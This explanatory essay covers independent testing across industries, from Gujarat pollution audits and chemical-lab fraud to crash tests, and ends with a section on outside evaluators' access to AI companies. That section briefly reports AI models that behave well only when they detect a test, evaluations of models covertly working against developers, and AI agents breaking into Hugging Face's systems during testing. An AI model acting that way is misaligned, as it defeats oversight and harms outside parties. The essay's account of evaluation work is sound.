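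Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in that group than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water, and the small drop in air pollution could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

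The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and still exceeded the limit afterwards. This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had the plant's power cut off over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate reports therefore gave only the plants likely to be punished a reason to clean up. A regulator that never punished anyone would probably have got accurate reports without any fall in pollution.

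Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of paying auditors from a central fund, or of any of the other three changes. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not test each change separately and expect a clear answer.

One clue is that the pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy, although something else could have changed at the same time. Another is that auditors under the old system became more accurate after the colleges unexpectedly checked one of their plants.

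The parts probably also need each other. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. An auditor assigned at random can take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. If repeat checks are the only change, leniency is still a good way to win clients, and a higher fee alone removes none of these incentives. Reformers have also proposed paying AI evaluators from a central fund, an arrangement known as pooled funding, but Gujarat provides no evidence that pooled funding works by itself.

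Repeat checks were also unusually easy in Gujarat, because a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later and everybody accepted its reading as a fair test of the first. Researchers studying slow lead poisoning in 1925 had no such second reading. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether the people doing the repeat checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

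### Carmakers and the government share the bill

Since 1980, carmakers have helped pay for the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, to study the harm their products do. The EPA and the motor industry set it up that year to research the health effects of vehicle emissions. Twenty-four companies contributed in 1986, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the GAO, Congress's watchdog. A later EPA description gives 28. The agency and the companies were each supposed to provide half of the core budget, and the institute's president told the Senate that they funded it "jointly and equally" (Greenbaum (2001), in *The Health Effects of Air Emissions from the Transportation Sector*).

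The sponsors have a say in what the institute studies, because it consults them, along with others, when it writes its research plan every five years. After that, two committees of scientists take over. The research committee invites proposals, chooses which studies to fund and oversees the work. The board of directors reviews how the committee made its choice before giving final approval for the funding. When a study is finished, the review committee has experts examine the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

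Because the committees are separate, the people who judge a finished study are not the ones who chose it and might want it to look like a success. In 2025 the two committees had 20 members in total, all from universities, and nobody served on both, according to the membership lists in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

The institute also publishes a report on every study it funds, together with the review committee's commentary. A carmaker therefore cannot pay for five estimates and publish one, as the company in the opening example did. It also matters that the companies compete with one another and pay into the same budget. If Ford disliked a result and left, General Motors and Toyota would still be paying.

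The institute's best-known test came in the late 1990s. Harvard's Six Cities study had followed adults in six American cities and found that death rates were higher where the air contained more fine particles. The EPA relied on it, and on a larger study using American Cancer Society data, when it set new air pollution standards in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable, but the data were not public because the records contained private information about the participants.

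The institute arranged for an independent team to have access to the data under conditions that protected the participants' privacy. The team checked the original work and then tried other methods of analysis. Its report, published in 2000, confirmed the findings. Industry had helped to pay for the institute, yet the report strengthened the case for standards that many companies opposed. One case can't show that sponsors never influence the institute's work, but a captured organisation would have been unlikely to produce this result. The arrangement also gave critics a way to have disputed data checked by people whom neither side employed, which Kehoe's opponents never had.

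The funding has since become less equal. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants for the institute's air pollution programme fell to $2.2 million, from $4.3 million the year before, while industry contributed $5.3 million in both years. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for separate research on energy, mostly oil and gas, so in total it still gave more than industry did. The institute spent more than it received, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

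A new EPA grant, which began in September 2025, is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records. The previous one, described in the EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*, was worth $25 million, also over five years. The agency's average contribution has dropped from $5 million a year to $3 million. If industry keeps paying what it paid in 2025, it will provide nearly two-thirds of the combined industry and EPA funding. The accounts don't separate carmakers' money from that of other companies, such as ExxonMobil, so the carmakers' exact share of the core budget is unclear. The institute still says on its website that it "typically receives balanced funding" (Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*).

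The committees work as before, and nothing suggests that the institute's findings have changed. But when the two sides paid equal shares, the institute could risk annoying either one, and it would now be hurt more if the companies left. The government isn't a neutral funder either. The federal record lists the new grant under three policy goals. One is clean air, and the others are to "restore American energy dominance" and to protect and bring back American jobs in the car industry.

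### Auditors after Enron

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a true picture, and investors who have never seen the company's books rely on the auditors' findings. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning large fees from Enron for consulting.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board, a private nonprofit, decides who may audit companies listed on American stock markets, investigates auditors and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The board's inspectors select some audits and review the auditor's files. This is similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that the inspectors don't audit the company again.

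The board that oversees auditors gets most of its money from a pooled levy on listed companies and brokers, but a listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Since the 2002 act, a committee of directors who don't work in the company's management has made that decision. This puts some distance between the auditor and the executives who prepare the accounts, but the directors may also prefer a clean report.

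Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, had asked Congress to go further and make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Eleven years later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Copying Gujarat's random assignment in full could be impractical for big companies, because each new auditor may need a long time to learn the books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Compulsory rotation would be a smaller step, but it may not achieve much if the company picks the replacement. Gujarat's factories already had to change auditors after three years, and auditors still falsely reported nearly a third of the readings as legal.

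## When did governments and insurers build laboratories of their own?

In Gujarat, engineering colleges caught false pollution readings by measuring the same chimneys again. A regulator that only reads company reports can't do this. It may notice that a report is incomplete or contradicts itself, but it will usually miss a bad or invented test that is written up well. In the 1970s the American government set up its own research on nuclear reactors and chemicals, separate from the people who promoted or sold them. Car insurers, by contrast, started testing because they paid for the crashes.

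### A cooling system nobody had tested

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote nuclear power and decide whether each reactor was safe. In 1956 its own advisory committee had doubts about a new type of reactor planned in Michigan. The AEC voted three to one to let construction go ahead and refused to show the committee's report to the state's governor. According to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than to assume that companies would build reactors.

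By the late 1960s, electricity companies were ordering reactors far larger than any in operation. If a big pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt, because it would keep producing heat after the reactor had shut down. Experts had relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity, but in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a molten core might break through it. Public safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with fresh water after a leak. The AEC had little experimental evidence that these systems worked. It had been planning a test reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), since the early 1960s, but the project was years late, partly because the AEC had moved money from safety research to developing a new kind of reactor.

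In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests in which they heated a model core electrically, let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the coolant from reaching the core, and it ran out through the original break. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor, and its water channels were different, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC used to judge reactors. Reading more company documents would not have revealed the problem, because they relied on the same kind of calculations.

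The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim rules for emergency cooling, which took effect immediately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to settle the technical questions for all reactors at once. The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and filled more than 22,000 pages. They seriously damaged the AEC's credibility but led to only fairly small changes in the final rule, such as lowering the highest temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

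Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. One new agency took over energy research and development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. One reason for the split was the complaint that the same agency could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Another was that President Nixon had asked, after the Arab oil embargo, for an agency that would license reactors faster.

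The same law gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. Under *42 USC 5845*, its director recommends the research that the NRC needs for its licensing decisions. The office did not get its own laboratories, but it decides what to study and pays outside laboratories to do the work, mainly the national laboratories that had belonged to the AEC.

### What confirmatory research means

People in the nuclear industry call this work confirmatory research. A company that wants a licence must still supply the data to show that its design is safe. The regulator's research uses experiments to check both the company's evidence and the regulator's own methods of judging it. Congress did not want the NRC to develop reactor designs, because the NRC would then have to judge its own work.

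LOFT, when it finally ran, had a small but real nuclear core. Before each test, analysts used computer models to predict how hot the fuel would get. Operators then opened valves to imitate a broken pipe, let the emergency system respond and compared the measured temperatures with the predictions. In the first such test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, the fuel stayed much cooler than the models used for licensing would have predicted, partly because water wetted the rods again early in the test. Some researchers wondered whether the sensors attached to the outside of the rods had helped to cool them, so the result needed checking.

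The emergency systems seemed to work better than critics had feared. In 1988 the NRC used evidence from LOFT and many other experiments to let companies replace its deliberately pessimistic calculations with more realistic ones, provided they estimated the uncertainty. This later helped some plants get permission to run at higher power. An independent research programme can therefore help the industry, and the results are easier to believe when the regulator has chosen the experiments.

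The NRC's research also had a serious gap. The regulator had gained control of the experiments, but until 1979 most of the research concentrated on large pipes breaking suddenly, and slow leaks got less attention. In March of that year a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and water slowly leaked out. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

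### Invented data at Industrial Bio-Test

Makers of pesticides and many other chemicals had to give the government animal studies, which they often bought from commercial laboratories. The largest, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories near Chicago, had performed about 22,000 toxicology studies and was doing more than a third of such tests in the country. In 1976, FDA inspectors compared some of its final reports with the raw data and found that they did not match.

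Schneider's article *Faking It*, written shortly before the laboratory's managers went on trial, uses grand jury testimony to describe conditions there. In a room that staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system sprayed the cages, and 80% of the animals in one two-year study died. Rats and mice escaped and bred with wild ones. Technicians hunted the loose animals with bottles of chloroform, and the fumes killed mice still in their cages.

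One of the technicians, Philip Smith, testified about a study of two farm chemicals. It should have lasted 18 months, but the laboratory killed the mice after 14. The study needed a comparison group of mice that ate a known carcinogen, to show that these mice could develop cancer, but too few mice in that group had survived. Smith said his managers told him to take the figures from another study, in which staff had painted a carcinogen on the animals' skin, and convert them into an equivalent dose in food. When Canadian officials asked for a full list of deaths, he spent much of the next four or five months inventing a numbering system that would agree with a false table.

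The Canadian officials had been suspicious enough to ask for the raw data, but the laboratory still fooled them. To detect this kind of fraud, an inspector has to visit the laboratory and compare its reports with its original records, or someone else has to repeat the study.

The laboratory was not very independent of its customers, either. Paul Wright, a Monsanto chemist, moved there to run the rat studies while the laboratory was testing Monsanto's products, then went back to Monsanto as manager of toxicology. A federal court convicted him and two colleagues of fraud in 1983.

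Schneider reports that more than 10,000 of the laboratory's studies had supported products on the American market. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an opinion piece about the transcript of a meeting on the affair, says the EPA accepted that over 80% of the laboratory's test results were invalid. The EPA used "invalid" to cover more than invented results. In an account of its review, it explained that a study was valid if the raw data supported the final report, so lost records could also make a study invalid. It also counted studies as invalid if the manufacturer had chosen not to audit them.

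Most of the products stayed on sale while their makers replaced the missing evidence. The EPA decided in 1980 that it would consider withdrawing a pesticide if all the data behind it were invalid. Some of the original studies of Monsanto's best-known weedkiller, Roundup, were invalid, and the company says in *Testing fraud* (2005) that it repeated them all.

### What Good Laboratory Practice checks

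The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, proposed in 1976 and in force from June 1979, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany*. The EPA (1983) issued its own version and named the Industrial Bio-Test affair as the reason. A laboratory must write down its plan and procedures, look after the animals properly, calibrate its equipment and keep the raw data. Staff who are not running the study must check it. An inspector should then be able to trace a figure in the final report back to an individual animal.

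But a laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly designed experiment. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argued that this had happened with bisphenol A, a chemical in hard plastics and food-can linings that acts like a weak form of the hormone oestrogen. American and European regulators had declared it safe at the levels people were exposed to, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed the rules. They gave much less weight to hundreds of publicly funded studies, mainly because the university scientists who ran them had not followed the same rules. Many of those studies had reported harm at low doses.

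One of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at daily doses of at least 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, more than 100 times what women take in contraceptive pills. A weak oestrogen could easily have no visible effect on such an animal. Two other studies included a positive control, a group of animals given a drug known to cause the effect in question. The drug had no effect on them, which normally means that the experiment has failed, but the published articles did not acknowledge this.

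Five people from industry associations replied in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that regulators should not use the rules as their only criterion, but defended giving more weight to studies that followed them. Regulators can audit every record of such a study, whereas a journal's reviewers see only a summary and rarely look at the raw data. This is a good argument, and Industrial Bio-Test is the best evidence for it. University research can also suffer from selective publication, as the antidepressant trials did.

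Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) replied in *Good Laboratory Practices*, raising new problems with the most recent industry study. The published article gave the age of the mice as about 14 weeks, but its lead author told an American hearing that they were six months old and a German one that they were five. A fire had also released bisphenol A into the laboratory about three years before the experiments, so the comparison animals may have been exposed too, as the comparison group was in Kehoe's studies of lead. The confusion over ages gives some support to both sides, because the rules did not prevent the mistake but do require the kind of records that could settle how old the mice were.

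### The government as the customer

The US government set up the National Toxicology Program in 1978 to bring together chemical testing that several health agencies had been doing separately. Very little was known about the long-term effects of most chemicals in use. The programme chooses a chemical, designs the study, and publishes the results after outside scientists have discussed a draft in public. It often hires commercial laboratories for the animal work. Unlike Industrial Bio-Test, these laboratories work for a customer that does not sell the chemical, so they gain nothing by finding it harmless.

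A two-year cancer study in rats and mice costs millions of dollars, and the whole process takes much longer, so the programme can test only a small share of the chemicals on the market. Other agencies can also disregard its findings. The programme advises the FDA, but in 2008 the FDA released a draft declaring bisphenol A safe before the programme had published its final report on the chemical. Myers and colleagues say the draft contradicted the programme's conclusions.

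The two bodies later tried to settle the dispute with a shared set of rats. An FDA laboratory raised them under Good Laboratory Practice and sent tissue and animals to 14 university teams, which used newer tests. In 2018 the FDA again saw little sign of harm at low doses, while several university teams reported effects. Using the same animals dealt with the complaint about record keeping, but the researchers still disagreed about which changes in a rat count as harm. European regulators have since become much stricter about bisphenol A than the FDA.

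### Who wrote the Roundup review?

A company can also influence how regulators and other scientists interpret the studies. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a long review of the safety of Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. Scientists and regulators cited it for years before the journal retracted it in late 2025.

The retraction notice, by the journal's co-editor Martin van den Berg, gives several reasons. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being credited, and Monsanto may have paid the named authors. On cancer, the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other research. Williams, the only author still alive, did not answer the journal's questions. The evidence that Monsanto staff wrote parts of the review came from company emails that emerged in lawsuits. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,”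 journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes one in which a Monsanto scientist suggested paying outsiders to "edit & sign their names" to the company's work, and recalled handling the 2000 review that way.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the review adequately disclosed Monsanto's role. A large group of toxicologists also wants the journal to reverse the retraction (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). The retraction means that readers who counted the review as an independent opinion were counting Monsanto's opinion again, but it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer.

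The EPA had a similar problem with a 2013 paper. The agency knew for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten the paper but kept relying on it without telling the public, according to *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a *Mother Jones* report. Good Laboratory Practice would not have exposed either case, because it covers what happens in a laboratory, not who writes the review.

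A government laboratory doesn't depend on the manufacturer, but it depends on politicians, who may also want a particular answer. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. campaigned against the weedkiller glyphosate for years and then, as health secretary, directed a lot of public money to research on it. In November 2026 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, where the National Toxicology Program has its headquarters, published three documents on glyphosate. Kennedy's allies said the documents contained new data that would force the government to restrict the weedkiller. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) found no new data in them and little evidence of a link with cancer.

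### Why insurers crash cars

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. In the late 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began crashing new models into a wall and publishing the results. It ran the tests at 35 miles an hour, while the legal standard was 30. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had to absorb 36% more of it. A car could therefore meet the standard and still do badly in the published test. In the 1990s the agency turned the results into star ratings that buyers could compare.

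Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it opened its own crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992. An insurer pays when a customer gets hurt or wrecks a car, so safer cars save it money. Its claims records also show which crashes do the most damage. If one insurer paid for all the research, its rivals would benefit for free, so it makes sense for insurers to share the cost. They have no reason to make a dangerous car look safe, though their interests differ slightly from a driver's, because they may favour a safety feature that reduces claims even if it makes the car more expensive.

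The institute can also buy its test cars from a dealer, so it doesn't need the maker's permission and knows it is testing the same cars customers buy.

The small-overlap test shows how the institute changed car design. By the late 2000s most new cars did well in its existing frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier, but people were still dying in frontal crashes in cars with good ratings. The institute studied these crashes and found that in many of them only the front corner had hit a tree, a pole or another car. A car's main crash-absorbing beams run lengthwise some distance in from the sides, so they absorb little of the energy when an object hits outside them. The crash can then push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet.

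In 2012 the institute began crashing cars into a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, with only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hitting the barrier. Of the first 11 models, all relatively expensive, two earned the top rating of good and one was rated acceptable. The other eight, including cars from BMW, Mercedes and Audi, were rated marginal or poor. No law required carmakers to pass the test, but the institute included it in its annual safety awards, which carmakers like to advertise. They soon began to strengthen the corners of their cars.

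Some carmakers strengthened only the corner that the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles, all rated good on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating. The institute then made the passenger side a separate test, and carmakers improved that side too. The carmakers that had strengthened only one corner did roughly what cigarette makers had done with ventilation holes. The FTC kept its flawed tar test for decades, but the institute added a new crash test within about a year. It could do so because it needed neither a new law nor the carmakers' agreement.

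The institute has estimated that drivers of cars rated good in the small-overlap test are about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Other differences between the cars may explain part of this. But the institute can check its test against deaths on the road, which puts it in a much stronger position than anyone who predicts cancer in people from tumours in rats.

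### Who can cut the budget

Congress pays for most government safety research through yearly budgets, and such work is easy to cut because the harm may not appear for years. The NRC's research budget fell by well over half between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. LOFT ran for its last few years only because other countries agreed to share the cost. The FTC closed its cigarette laboratory in 1987 to cut costs. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its research office, which had supplied much of the science behind its rules. Government AI institutes also depend on budgets that politicians can change.

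A government can weaken independent measurement by changing the assumptions that scientists use. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives a recent example from nuclear regulation. American rules have long been based on the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reaffirmed this assumption in 2021, when it rejected petitions to drop it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider and to adopt limits based on a threshold, below which it would treat radiation as harmless. The order cited no new evidence. Kehoe's case for leaded petrol also depended on a threshold, but he had some measurements to support it.

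The same article reports that the EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using the agency's central programme for assessing how dangerous individual chemicals are. The offices that write policy are to make those assessments themselves. Officials who want a particular rule would then also judge the evidence for it, which brings back part of the arrangement that Congress ended in nuclear power in 1974.

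The insurers' institute does not depend on Congress, and its funders lose money when cars are dangerous. This probably protects its independence better than a legal guarantee would. But the institute exists because crashes are frequent and insurers pay for them within months. Leaded petrol did its damage over decades and never led to claims that insurers had to pay, so nobody had a comparable reason to fund research on it.

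## What can outside evaluators see and publish at AI companies?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety buys its test cars from a dealer. An AI evaluator can do much the same with a released model by opening an account and sending it questions. But safeguards on the public version can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on how many questions a customer can send can leave too few answers for reliable statistics, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The results also come too late to influence the release. To test a model earlier, or one that the company keeps for itself, an evaluator needs an agreement with the company. That agreement determines what the evaluator sees and how much of it becomes public.

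### What each kind of access reveals

Outside evaluators have often had only black-box access, meaning they can send a model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. Better black-box access includes the model's raw written reasoning and a copy of the model without safeguards, and METR had both for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or isn't trying.

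Black-box tests often miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and would need about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. If each run is a software task that takes hours, 3,000 runs may cost too much.

Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model computes as it works, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each possible next word. An evaluator can use them to work out how likely a particular dangerous answer is, even if the model never gives it. White-box access covers the whole model. The evaluator can read its activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, and can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that earlier training had suppressed. Activations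 may help expose a model that behaves well only because it detects the test, as Volkswagen's engines did. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access probably gives the most accurate results, and suggest it for models whose abilities have increased sharply. It also carries the most risk for the company, because somebody could steal the model or copy its design.

Even white-box access to a finished model does not show how the company trained it or what the company uses it for. Saved checkpoints can show when in training a bad behavior appeared, and training records can show whether the company rewarded it by mistake. Logs of internal use can show whether the model misbehaved while working for the company's own staff, and whether anyone noticed. Interviews with employees help evaluators find out what to ask for, which the academics who studied Meta in 2020 had trouble knowing. Sydney Von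 Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing".

Short deadlines can also limit what evaluators test. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR needs at least one to two weeks for its time horizon test, so a deadline like that would leave little time to fix a broken test and rerun it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

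### From a week's testing to a desk in the office

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. In February and March 2026, METR ran a broader assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and told it how staff used and monitored AI. No company had the right to approve the public report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but any of them could have dropped out before clearing its information for publication, without readers knowing. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

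METR published that report in May. A month later, it had weaker rights at OpenAI than it had for that report, because it needed the company's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a law or a common standard, an evaluator's rights depend on each negotiation.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the worst risks come from models a company already uses internally, and that these risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

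Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in September by promising "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and can use its internal systems. They were to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

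### What the contracts allow

Anthropic was the first company to start providing this access. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. The team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes their access to internal tools as nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

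On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI presented this as part of an accord that companies had signed at the White House. The table compares three of the arrangements, with a dash where a term is unclear. In the last column, alignment refers to whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

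| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models, and its safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Models | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk team uses them | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
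| Duration | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Company approval of the evaluator's staff | — | — | Required |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models |
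| Appeal | — | — | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the limits of Transluce's access, which it describes as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce decides what its report concludes, but its public findings can only concern released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. Anything it learns about the internal-only model will go into the complete version, which only the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive. At least some people outside management will therefore read that version, and Transluce can take complaints to them directly.

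Apollo has more time and a wider view of development. It will publish two reports, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work essential. One limit is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule makes some sense, since one employee may be mistaken about how a system works, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. OpenAI must also approve in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

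METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success. It can sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did, and it chooses what to look for within that run. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

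Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, but this is true only of binding standards. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a published standard for outside evaluations.

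### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

The most important test of an evaluator's publication rights so far came on 5 November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report covered how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If the speed-up is large, governments and other companies may have much less time to prepare for more powerful models than it seems from outside.

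According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work took place before the October arrangement began. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. In an ordinary outside test, by contrast, evaluators can use the model but learn little about the company.

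Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain and wrote that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

The evidence METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

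Inside access mattered even for this public part. From released models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

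METR then estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. In informal polls, staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration.

An outsider has already challenged the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the point that researchers need computing power to try out their ideas. One simple model makes progress proportional to

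(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing in the same proportion. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain, which would reduce METR's 80% to about 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. One could reply that the extra computing is itself a result of AI, because the company would have had less use for it otherwise. But Tadepalli infers the growth in computing from Anthropic's incentives, and the company could replace that inference with a number if it chose to publish one.

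### What Anthropic removed

The agreement gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information from the report before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

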